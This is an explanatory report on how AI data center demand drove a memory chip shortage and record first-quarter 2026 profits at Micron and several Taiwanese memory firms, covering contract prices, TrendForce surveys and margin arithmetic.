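# Memory makers' record profits in the first quarter of 2026

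## Memory chips, the firms that sell them and the AI shortage

In late April 2026, Taiwan's Commercial Times reported that five Taiwanese memory companies (ADATA, Nanya, Macronix, Apacer and Team Group) had each earned more in the first three months of the year than in all of 2025. Wccftech's *Memory Manufacturers Earned More In Q1 Than All of Last Year* reported the story in English. A few weeks earlier, Micron, a much larger American firm, had also announced a record quarter. AI data centers were buying memory faster than factories could make it, and the price large buyers paid for ordinary working memory had risen about 90% in one quarter.

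### The kinds of memory

DRAM is the working memory of computers, phones and servers. It holds the programs and data in use and loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power and provides the storage in solid-state drives (SSDs), phones and memory cards. NOR flash is a much smaller business. It holds little data but is reliable, so makers of cars, appliances and network equipment use it for the code that starts a device.

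DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of the DRAM standard for PCs and servers, and LPDDR is a low-power family used mainly in phones. Older generations stay in demand for years after a new one arrives. DDR4 was more than a decade old when Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, reported in *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that demand for it from car makers and industrial customers was strong.

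High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the manufacturer stacks the chips and connects the layers, and the stack sits beside an AI processor. This design is meant to move data faster. A single stack of HBM3E, one generation of HBM, transfers 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes per second for an ordinary DDR5 module, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, a research note from the investment bank William Blair. The industry calls all other DRAM conventional DRAM.

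### Chip makers and module makers

Very few firms can afford to own the factories that DRAM needs. The table below gives these firms' DRAM revenue in billions of US dollars. The figures come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, as reported in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

| Company | Country | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Share, first quarter 2026 |
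|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 10.4 | 37.3 | 38.5% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 12.2 | 28.0 | 28.8% |
| Micron | United States | 7.0 | 21.8 | 22.4% |
| CXMT | China | not listed | 7.3 | 7.6% |
| Nanya | Taiwan | 0.34 | 1.55 | 1.6% |
| Winbond | Taiwan | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| Whole industry | | about 31.6 | 97.0 | 100% |

*The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes 95% of global supply to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. By TrendForce's count, their share of DRAM revenue fell from a little over 93% in mid-2025 to just under 90% by early 2026, because CXMT was growing faster. The three are also large in NAND. SemiMedia ranked Samsung first in the third quarter of 2025 with 29.1% of NAND revenue, followed by SK hynix, the Japanese firm Kioxia, Western Digital (whose flash business now trades separately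 as SanDisk) and Micron. DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 2Q 2026* (2026) puts the three firms' combined DRAM and NAND revenue at $114.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 77% from the previous quarter.

Nanya and Macronix are far smaller chip makers. Nanya makes DRAM, much of it older types. Macronix makes NOR flash and some older NAND.

ADATA, Apacer and Team Group are module makers. They have no chip factories, so they buy finished memory chips, mount them on circuit boards and sell the result as memory sticks, drives and cards. Their main cost is memory itself, whereas a chip maker's costs are mostly wages, materials, and wear on buildings and machines, which change little when the price of memory doubles. The two kinds of firm can therefore report equally strong quarters for different reasons.

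### Prices and profits

Most memory is sold at a contract price, which a supplier and a large buyer such as a PC brand or a cloud company negotiate for a month, a quarter or longer. The spot price is what buyers pay for immediate delivery. The spot market is small, but changes in spot prices tend to affect the next round of contracts. TrendForce (2024) expected an oversupplied spot market to deepen the fall in contract prices at the start of 2025. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* dates the later surge in spot prices per bit to May 2025, months before the steepest contract increases.

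A memory firm's revenue is the amount of memory it ships, which the industry counts in bits, multiplied by the average selling price per bit. Accountants then subtract costs in stages. Here is an invented company before and after a 90% rise in its selling prices, with the amount it sells and its costs unchanged:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 190 |
| Cost of goods sold | 80 | 80 |
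| **Gross profit** | 20 | 110 |
| Operating expenses (research, sales, administration) | 12 | 12 |
| **Operating profit** | 8 | 98 |
| Other income (interest, currency gains) | 2 | 2 |
| Profit before tax | 10 | 100 |
| Tax at 20% | 2 | 20 |
| **Net profit** | 8 | 80 |

Revenue has nearly doubled, while net profit has grown tenfold. Gross margin, which is gross profit as a share of revenue, has risen from 20% to 58%. The lower the starting margin, the larger the percentage increase in profit, so even a huge increase means little for a firm that started with almost no profit. Headlines usually give net profit, but operating profit is a better guide to the memory business because it excludes "other income", which can include gains and losses unrelated to selling chips.

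Micron's quarter to late November 2025 shows the same arithmetic at full size. Micron shipped only slightly more DRAM bits than in the quarter before, but its DRAM prices rose about 20%. Gross margin for the whole company climbed 11 percentage points, to 56.8% of $13.6 billion in revenue. Operating expenses took $1.3 billion of the gross profit, which left $6.4 billion of operating income, and after $977 million in tax about $5.5 billion remained as net profit. (These are Micron's adjusted figures, which leave out certain items that formal accounting rules require.)

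Now suppose the invented company is a module maker that spends 75 of its 80 in costs on chips. If it filled its warehouse before the price rise, its costs stay at 80 until the old stock runs out, and the right-hand column applies to it exactly. When it has to restock at the new price, the same chips cost 142.5. Gross profit drops from 110 to 42.5 and gross margin to 22%, roughly where it began. The 67.5 difference was an inventory gain, which is profit from selling stock at today's price after buying it at an earlier, lower one. When prices fall, the effect reverses, and the firm with the most stock loses most. A chip maker, by contrast, keeps the wider margin as long as prices stay high, even if they stop rising.

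### The weak market of early 2025

Year-on-year figures for the first quarter of 2026 are measured against a weak quarter. At the end of 2024 TrendForce forecast that DDR4 prices would fall 10–15% in the following three months and DDR3 prices 3–8%, because consumer products were selling poorly and suppliers' stocks had been growing since the middle of the year. TrendForce also noted that buyers held stockpiles, Chinese suppliers planned to raise output, and manufacturers had turned some HBM capacity back to DDR5. A year later manufacturers would be doing the reverse. Forecasts on SemiMedia put the fall at 8–13% for DRAM as a whole and 10–15% for NAND. NAND revenue had already shrunk 6.2% in the last quarter of 2024, according to a TrendForce release on TechPowerUp, and TrendForce reported that all the large NAND suppliers planned to cut production. In Taiwan, ADATA's gross margin was only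 13.7% that quarter, according to the Taipei Times, and Nanya's revenue in April 2025 barely passed NT$3 billion (about US$95 million), according to Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026). The slide was easing by late March, as production cuts began to take effect and electronics brands brought orders forward to beat American tariffs, according to TrendForce summaries in I-Connect007's *Rising Inventories and Weak Seasonal Demand May Push 1Q25 NAND Flash Prices*. Year-on-year increases therefore reflect both recovery from a slump and the AI boom, and the percentage alone cannot separate them.

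### From AI orders to a general shortage

Demand for data center memory jumped late in 2025. In December Mehrotra told investors that customers' plans for AI data centers had sharply raised demand forecasts "over the last few months"; Micron had just raised its estimate of growth in server numbers for 2025 from 10% to the high teens. AI processors need HBM, and the servers around them need large amounts of conventional DRAM. Inference, the running of finished models for users, needs fast storage, so cloud companies also ordered data center SSDs. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) puts NAND orders for the first quarter far above what suppliers could produce, and some of that was stockpiling. By the middle of 2026 CSIS was citing estimates that data centers would take between 50% and 70% of that year's memory chips.

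Of the three products, HBM reduces the supply of the others the most. Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and can process only a limited number each month. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer as a bit of DDR5, a figure that Micron calls the trade ratio and expects to increase with every new generation. In June 2026, S&P Global (2026) summarized an update from a Micron executive that put the ratio at more than three to one and rising. Both figures therefore come from one manufacturer. If a factory that makes 100 wafers of DDR5 a week switches 30 of them to HBM, it loses 30 wafers' worth of DDR5 and gains only as many bits of HBM as 10 wafers of DDR5 would hold. Its total output of bits falls by a fifth, even though it is still running at full capacity.

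Suppliers made this trade because HBM, as Naji points out, brings in more revenue and profit per wafer than other DRAM. Micron also expected the HBM market to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, which would exceed the entire DRAM market of 2024.

TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026), from the first week of January, describes what followed for conventional DRAM. Suppliers were giving their most advanced production lines and their new capacity to HBM and server memory. They cut deliveries to both PC makers and module makers, and some PC makers then had to buy from the module makers at higher prices. Suppliers' own stocks were nearly exhausted, so shipments could grow only as fast as wafer output.

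The big three also moved production lines from older products to newer processes, and could no longer meet all the demand for DDR4 and DDR3. Evertiq reports that customers they couldn't supply turned to Nanya and Winbond. In flash memory, Samsung was similarly winding down an older type of NAND.

NAND suppliers had come out of a year of production cuts, and several of them also make DRAM. TrendForce found that these companies began converting some of their NAND lines to DRAM because it had become so profitable, even as cloud companies were ordering more drives than the industry could build. Suppliers also shifted NAND output from laptop drives to data center drives.

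Two of TrendForce's January forecasts suggest that the shortage had spread largely because products competed for factory space, not because demand for them had risen. Orders for graphics memory had softened after Nvidia lowered sales targets for its gaming cards, but prices were still rising because graphics memory and DDR5 are made on similar production lines. Demand for laptop SSDs was also falling, yet TrendForce expected their contract prices to rise by at least 40%, the largest increase of any NAND product.

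Cloud companies bid up prices because they cared more about securing supply than about cost, and buyers in other industries had to match their prices or lose their allocation, according to a February summary of TrendForce's findings on I-Connect007. A phone maker is much less able to match those prices than a firm spending $100 billion on data centers, since memory can be up to 30% of the input cost of a phone or laptop, according to the CSIS figures. By late November 2025, TrendForce (2025) already expected contract prices to rise rapidly for both old and new types of DRAM, in every major use.

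### Why supply could not follow

A chipmaker can produce more memory by moving to a finer process, which fits more bits on each wafer, or by running more wafers through its existing plants. Both methods have limits. Micron expected industry shipments of DRAM and NAND bits to grow only about 20% in 2026, and said that supply, not demand, was holding growth to that rate. Larger increases require new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made.

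Building and equipping a new memory plant takes at least two years, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, and Micron said in December 2025 that lead times for cleanrooms were getting longer. At that point Micron expected the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory in operation by the end of 2028 and supply from New York in 2030 or later. It plans to install the machines at its new Hiroshima plant in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. Swain's (2026) *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* reports Mehrotra's remark that a new factory's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after its first wafers. So no factory that a supplier began building when prices took off in late 2025 could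 have supplied customers by the first quarter of 2026.

Construction times are not the only explanation offered for the shortage. *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, describes supply as "more controlled than constrained" and argues that producers remember earlier gluts, hold back volume on purpose and let prices reflect the scarcity. At the start of 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory in stock, according to TechInsights. Micron said it was "disappointed" to leave demand unmet, and it raised its investment plan for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $20 billion and brought its first Idaho factory forward. In the same remarks, it also promised to stay "disciplined" about spending. IDC does not estimate how much output the producers held back, so it is hard to judge how strong its argument is. The restraint that mattered for the first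 quarter of 2026 probably came earlier, when suppliers held off building factories and slowed down NAND lines while prices were low.

The suppliers expect the shortage to last. Samsung told investors in July 2026 that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would persist through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK hynix held a similar view in October (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Micron said it could not see when supply and demand would return to balance. The chief executive of Team Group told Herbst (2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*) that balance was unlikely before late 2028. By late November, the head of Micron's Japanese unit put deliveries at about half of the DRAM that customers requested. That figure may overstate the shortfall, because buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, and CIGI mentions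 reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers.

All of these forecasters sell memory, and customers who expect a shortage until 2028 are more willing to sign long contracts. Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements when it made its forecast. Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy that does not sell chips, expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as DRAM capacity expands (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). However, Swain reports that Micron had already committed more than three quarters of its 2027 output, much of it under contracts that require customers to pay even if they don't take the memory. Buyers do not usually accept such terms if they expect prices to fall within the year. If the shortage eases earlier than forecast, the most likely cause is CXMT. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter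 of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, although restrictions on the technology it can buy limit how advanced its chips can be.

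## How contract prices rose about 90% in one quarter

The figure of about 90% is a survey estimate from TrendForce, which collects memory prices through its DRAMeXchange division. Memory suppliers and their customers keep their prices confidential, so everyone else depends on research firms that ask both sides what prices they agreed on.

### How TrendForce measures prices

DRAMeXchange asks PC makers what they paid for DRAM and manufacturers what they charged. The answers vary with order size and the relationship between the two firms, and DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* gives only the highest, lowest and average price for each product. It updates most DRAM and NAND prices monthly, and prices for phone memory and data center drives quarterly. According to DRAMeXchange's *FAQ*, the survey leaves out special deals between suppliers and a small group of strategic customers. That could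 be a significant gap in 2026, when a few cloud companies were buying a large share of all memory. However, TrendForce's quarterly comments on server DRAM take those companies' long-term agreements into account.

TrendForce also estimates each product group's quarterly price change, usually as a range five percentage points wide. At the start of a quarter, this is a forecast because buyers and sellers are still negotiating. Months later, after suppliers have reported their revenue, TrendForce sometimes publishes the actual rise.

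Forecast and realized price increases can be far apart. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce at first expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise 8–13%. On 29 October, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23% and warned that it would probably go higher. Prices actually rose 45–50%, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026).

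### The forecasts for the first quarter

TrendForce's forecasts started too low again in 2026. The table shows how much it expected contract prices to rise from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. A dash means it gave no figure.

| Product | Forecast of 5 January | Forecast of February |
|---|---|---|
| **Conventional DRAM** | 55–60% | 90–95% |
| PC DRAM | – | over 100% |
| Server DRAM | over 60% | about 90% |
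| Phone DRAM (LPDDR4X and LPDDR5X) | – | about 90% |
| Conventional DRAM and HBM together | – | 80–85% |
| **NAND flash** | 33–38% | 55–60% |
| Laptop SSDs | at least 40% | – |
| Data center SSDs | – | 53–58% |

The figure for DRAM and HBM together dates from 26 February, and the rest of the right-hand column from 2 February. By 2 February a third of the quarter had passed, but some of the quarter's contracts were not yet settled. Most American phone brands had settled theirs from late 2025 onward, while TrendForce expected Chinese brands to make real progress only toward the end of February, after the Lunar New Year.

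PC DRAM prices rose the most, even though laptop sales were weakening. PC makers had run down their memory stocks by shipping more machines than expected at the end of 2025, and even the largest brands, which had guaranteed allocations, were running low. American and Chinese cloud companies were still negotiating their annual server DRAM agreements in January and bidding against each other for limited supply.

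On 1 June, TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) put the actual increase in conventional DRAM contract prices at about 93–98%, slightly higher than the "about 90%" in April news stories.

The evidence for NAND is less direct. The five largest suppliers' revenue rose 83.7%, to more than $38.9 billion, and TrendForce found that average selling prices were generally higher than expected. If prices had risen only 55–60%, these firms would have needed to ship 15–19% more bits than in the previous quarter. That is unlikely for an industry with no spare capacity, so the February forecast for NAND was probably too low as well.

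### The path from late 2025 to the end of 2026

Quarterly increases compound. If a conventional DRAM chip cost $10 in the third quarter of 2025, a 45–50% rise took it to $14.50–15.00, and a further 93–98% rise took it to about $28–30, nearly triple the price six months earlier. The table continues the calculation with TrendForce's figures. The first two price increases are realized, the third-quarter figure is an estimate from October, and the other two are forecasts. The low and high prices are calculated by compounding the low and high ends of the increases, so the price range widens every quarter.

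| Quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract price | Price of a chip that cost $10 in Q3 2025 | Growth in DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | $14.50–15.00 | 29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | $28–30 | 81% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | $44–48 | 59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | $50–57 | 24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | $55–66 | not yet known |

Separate estimates from Counterpoint Research fit this path. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%. Revenue per bit had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. That is a little below the five to nearly six times in the table because Counterpoint's number includes HBM, whose price rose less. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, puts the average price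 at $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the chips in a 16-gigabyte memory stick cost about $243, compared with roughly $54 a year before.

TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast second-quarter increases of 58–63% for conventional DRAM and 70–75% for NAND. In early May, ADATA told investors that both would rise by more than 40%, according to Borecraft's *Adata says DRAM and NAND are up 40% in Q2* (2026). Borecraft suggests that ADATA gave the lower figure because it was either being cautious with investors or seeing a different blend of prices. "More than 40%" is also a minimum, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict.

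The actual results were closer to TrendForce's numbers. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* describes the growth in bit shipments as modest, so most of the increase must have come from prices. NAND contracts settled above expectations, according to Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*. NewMaxx's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026) reports that the top five brands' revenue grew 77%.

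For the third quarter, ADATA gave the higher estimate. Its chairman, Simon Chen, said memory makers had told customers to expect increases of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND, according to TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). TrendForce's own forecast, in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), was 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for NAND. The two may have differed partly because they measured different things. Chen was reporting what suppliers asked for, and buyers resisted. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for early August describes contract talks that slipped by weeks because the two sides could not agree. TrendForce's forecast was also an average that included cloud companies whose multi-year agreements limited price increases. In *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), TrendForce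 expected most of the rise in server DRAM prices to come from customers without such agreements and from extra volume outside them, so a buyer with no agreement could easily have faced a larger increase than the average.

For DRAM, Chen may have been closer. In October, TrendForce still estimated that third-quarter prices had risen 13–18% for conventional DRAM and 8–13% with HBM included, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). But figures released on 1 December showed that DRAM revenue had grown 24.5% that quarter, to $192.6 billion. If prices had risen only 8–13%, suppliers would have had to ship 10–15% more bits in one quarter, while Counterpoint's figures show bit shipments growing about 4% over a whole year. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives no final price figure but attributes the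 revenue growth mainly to contract prices, which rose because American cloud companies placed additional orders after signing their long-term agreements.

Even so, price growth had slowed sharply since the spring. Besides the agreements, TrendForce cited limits on what consumers would pay. PC and phone makers were raising retail prices and losing sales. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* reports that phone makers had built up 12 to 14 weeks of DRAM stock and were in no hurry to accept new quotes. The rise in phone DRAM prices slowed to 8–13%. A shortage of server processors also held back cloud companies, which were buying memory faster than they could finish servers.

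TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND. By this point, price ceilings cover nearly half of the DRAM customers buy. TrendForce expects price growth to speed up only for data center SSDs.

### The outlook for 2027

TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly, by 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. It presented these figures in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, these increases would raise prices by 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects smaller increases in the first quarter and stable prices from about the middle of the year.

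Neither firm forecasts a fall. Even if prices stopped rising after December 2026, buyers would pay over a quarter more in 2027 than they did on average in 2026, because most of the 2026 increase came partway through the year. TrendForce expects further rises because it forecasts that the supply of server memory modules will grow only 15–20% in 2027, much more slowly than shipments of server processors. NAND may be different, since the title of a July 2026 TrendForce report pairs "DRAM Structural Tightness" with "NAND Flash Oversupply" for 2027.

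The outlook depends heavily on a few buyers. TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by 50%. This implies that their memory spending more than doubles and their spending on everything else falls by about 9%. It is hard to see why companies would build so many more data centers while spending less on everything else that goes into them. Either their budgets will have to grow faster than TrendForce assumes, or they will buy less memory at these prices.

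### Spot prices and contract prices

DRAMeXchange estimates that the spot market handles about 5–10% of DRAM output. Many of the buyers and sellers are module makers, distributors and brokers. DRAMeXchange updates most spot prices three times a day, mainly from completed trades. The spot price is normally above the contract price in a shortage and below it in a glut, when sellers who need to clear stock may sell below cost.

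Spot prices react within hours and contract prices within weeks or months, so the spot market often turns first. In 2021, TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would fall 3–8% in the fourth quarter after three quarters of increases, partly because spot prices had already fallen, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #contract*.

Contract prices do not always follow spot prices. In July 2019, spot prices rose 24% on average, but the contract price of an 8-gigabyte DDR4 module fell from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explains that the spot market was too small to reduce suppliers' large stocks, which determined what the big buyers were willing to pay.

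Retail prices for DDR5 memory kits fell in the United States and China in March 2026, according to TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*. But the boom continued, and DRAM revenue grew by more than half in the next three months. Cloud companies, which buy under contract, were still willing to pay higher prices after shoppers no longer were.

### Why suppliers' average prices rose less

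When contract prices rise 95%, the average price a supplier receives per bit may rise less. In the fourth quarter of 2025, conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50%, while average selling prices rose about 40% at Samsung, around 25% at SK hynix and 17% at Micron, according to TrendForce.

Results differed partly because contracts were negotiated at different times. Micron had negotiated earlier than its Korean competitors, so it was still delivering memory at lower prices when the market rose. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) also notes that results vary a good deal with contract timing and structure.

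HBM has a larger effect. The three big suppliers negotiate its price once a year, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), so it could not rise with quarterly contract prices. HBM contract prices declined in 2026, partly because a new supplier had entered the market. For example, a hypothetical supplier might earn $30 of every $100 in revenue from HBM and $70 from conventional DRAM. If conventional prices rise 95% and HBM prices stay the same, the $70 becomes $136.50 and total revenue rises to $166.50. The supplier's average price rises by about two thirds, even though every conventional customer pays the full increase. SK hynix, which had the highest share of HBM in its shipments, increased its DRAM revenue by 62.5% in the first quarter, while Samsung's rose 93.4%.

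This also temporarily removed HBM's advantage in revenue and profit per wafer. By the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue, at a lower margin, than a wafer of server DDR5, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook*. Suppliers entered the talks for 2027 determined to correct this, and TrendForce now expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year.

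The mix of other products also affects the average price. During 2026 some server buyers switched from 96 and 128 GB modules to 32 and 64 GB modules to control their costs, and TrendForce cites this shift as one reason for the slower price growth in the third quarter. A firm that sells mostly older DRAM, such as Nanya, will also have a different average price from one that sells server memory.

Micron's quarter runs from about the start of December to the end of February, so it includes one month at the old calendar quarter's prices and two at the new. If prices changed only on the first day of each calendar quarter, by the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, a firm with Micron's calendar would report an increase of about 83% for the period to February, compared with 95% for a firm on the calendar year. In the next quarter, the firm with Micron's calendar would report the larger increase, 68%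 compared with 60%, because its previous quarter included a month at prices from before the January increase.

### From price to margin

For a single chip with price P and cost C, the gross margin before a price rise is m = 1 − C/P, so the cost is a fraction 1 − m of the price. If the price rises by a fraction r and the cost stays the same, that fraction shrinks, because the price it is measured against has been multiplied by 1 + r. This gives:

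**new margin = 1 − (1 − old margin) ÷ (1 + price rise)**

The table shows a hypothetical chip that costs $7 to make and initially sells for $10. Its price goes through two increases about as large as those of early 2026, then two quarters in which it halves.

| | Price | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | $7.00 | $3.00 | 30% |
| Price rises 95% | $19.50 | $7.00 | $12.50 | 64% |
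| Price rises 60% | $31.20 | $7.00 | $24.20 | 78% |
| Price falls 50% | $15.60 | $7.00 | $8.60 | 55% |
| Price falls 50% | $7.80 | $7.00 | $0.80 | 10% |

The first increase adds 34 points to the margin and the second adds only 14, even though the second nearly doubles the profit per chip. Margin can never reach 100%, so a firm with a high margin has little room to raise it but can still double its profit.

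If prices halve while costs stay the same, a firm with a 78% gross margin loses nearly two thirds of its gross profit, and a second halving takes almost all of the rest. Gross profit reaches zero when the percentage fall in price equals the margin, so a firm with a 30% margin has none left after a 30% drop, compared with 78% for the first firm. Memory makers can therefore go from record profits to losses without selling fewer chips.

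The formula works only if the cost stays the same, which is roughly true for chip makers. For Micron's quarter ending in late November 2025, when DRAM prices rose 20%, the formula predicts a margin of 55%, and the actual margin was 56.8%. The difference could have come from lower unit costs or from NAND. For a module maker, the formula works only while stock bought at the old price lasts.

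## Micron: a record quarter reported in March

On 18 March 2026, Micron (2026) reported revenue of $23.86 billion for its second fiscal quarter, up from $13.64 billion in the previous quarter and $8.05 billion a year earlier. Net profit was $13.79 billion, almost nine times the year-earlier figure. The quarter's profit also exceeded the $8.54 billion Micron earned in all of fiscal 2025, according to AP's *Micron* (2025).

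The quarter ran from 28 November 2025 to 26 February 2026, about five weeks ahead of the January–March quarter that the Taiwanese firms report. It therefore includes December, before the January price increases, and leaves out March. TrendForce puts Micron's DRAM revenue for January to March at $21.8 billion, $3 billion more than Micron reported for its fiscal quarter, most likely because TrendForce's figure includes March instead of December.

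### Price and volume

Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, gave separate figures for prices and shipments in the company's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). All changes in the table are relative to the previous quarter.

| | DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to November 2025 | $10.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Revenue, quarter to February 2026 | $18.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
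| Change in revenue | +74% | +82% |
| Change in average selling price | mid-60s percent | high-70s percent |
| Change in bit shipments | mid-single-digit percent | low-single-digit percent |

Micron's DRAM prices rose 65% and it sold 5% more bits, so DRAM revenue rose 73%. Its NAND prices rose 78% and it sold 2% more bits, so NAND revenue rose 82%. Micron's total revenue grew by $10.2 billion, but it would have grown by only about $0.6 billion if the company had sold the extra bits at the old prices.

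Murphy said the price increases "included favorable mix", meaning Micron sold a larger share of expensive products, so prices for the same products rose somewhat less.

Micron's DRAM prices still rose much less than the 93–98% that TrendForce found for conventional DRAM contracts. Part of the gap arises because Micron's fiscal quarters differ from calendar quarters. Measured over Micron's fiscal quarters, the increase in contract prices would have been about 83%. HBM probably explains much of the rest. By mid-December, Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would supply in 2026, so those prices could not rise with the market. If HBM prices had stayed flat while all other DRAM rose 83%, HBM would have had to make up a little over a fifth of Micron's DRAM revenue before the increase to bring the average rise down to 65%.

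Micron's increase for NAND was well above the 55–60% that TrendForce forecast in February, even though Micron's quarter included December. This is further evidence that the forecast was too low.

Micron also underestimated the quarter, even though it could see its own orders and contracts, which TrendForce could not. On 17 December, almost three weeks into the quarter, it forecast revenue of about $18.7 billion and a gross margin of about 68%. If costs stayed the same, that margin implied a price rise of around 35%, roughly half the actual increase.

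### How much of the margin came from price

Gross margin rose from 56.8% to 74.9%, on Micron's adjusted figures. Weighted by the previous quarter's revenue, the DRAM and NAND price increases average about 68%. Putting that into the margin formula gives:

**1 − (1 − 0.568) ÷ 1.68 = 0.743**

Higher prices alone would therefore have raised the margin to about 74.3%, accounting for 17.5 points of the 18.1-percentage-point increase. Micron gives its price changes only as rough ranges, so the contribution from prices could be about 17 to 18 points. Lower production costs and the better product mix account for the rest, though the price figures already include some of the mix effect.

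The formula works well here because Micron's costs barely rose. Its cost of goods sold increased from $6.00 billion to $6.11 billion, or 1.8%, while revenue rose 75%. Compared with a year earlier, cost of goods sold was up 20% and revenue had nearly tripled. Research, sales and administration cost only slightly more than in the previous quarter. As a result, about 98 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit, and about 84 cents became net profit after tax and other items.

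Micron's inventory was worth about $8.3 billion at the end of the quarter, $62 million more than at the start, so the company was selling memory about as fast as it made it rather than running down old stock.

Micron's operations generated $11.9 billion of cash, less than its net profit, largely because the amount customers owed it rose by $7.1 billion to $17.3 billion. That amount equaled 73% of the quarter's revenue, compared with 75% in the quarter before, so it rose because customers owed more for each delivery, not because they were taking longer to pay. After $5.0 billion of capital spending, Micron had a record $6.9 billion of free cash flow. It used some of its cash to cut debt by $1.6 billion.

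### Why phones and PCs earned more than the cloud

Micron divides its business into four units, mostly by type of customer:

- The cloud memory unit sells HBM to all data center customers and other memory to the largest cloud companies.
- The core data center unit sells memory to smaller cloud companies, server makers and other businesses. It also sells SSDs to data centers of every size.
- The mobile and client unit sells memory and storage for phones and PCs.
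- The automotive and embedded unit supplies carmakers, industrial customers and makers of consumer devices.

| Unit | Revenue, quarter to February 2026 | Change from previous quarter | Gross margin a year earlier | Gross margin, previous quarter | Gross margin, quarter to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | $7.7 billion | +47% | 55% | 66% | 74% |
| Core data center | $5.7 billion | +139% | 47% | 51% | 74% |
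| Mobile and client | $7.7 billion | +81% | 15% | 54% | 79% |
| Automotive and embedded | $2.7 billion | +57% | 21% | 45% | 68% |

A year earlier, the cloud unit had by far the best margin and the worst belonged to the phone and PC unit, which had kept just 1% of its revenue as profit after research and other operating expenses. By February 2026 the phone and PC unit kept 76%, ten percentage points more than the cloud unit. It also earned the most of any unit, about $5.9 billion of Micron's $16.5 billion in adjusted operating profit. The phone and PC unit and the automotive unit together earned about 46% of that total from customers outside the data center, who were paying more because AI data centers had made memory scarce.

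The phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, so its average price must have risen by more than 81%. Its cost of goods fell by about 17%, judging by its revenue and margin. If the cost per bit stayed the same, shipments fell by a similar amount and the average price more than doubled. The cloud unit's revenue grew much less, and Murphy attributed that growth to higher prices and a better mix.

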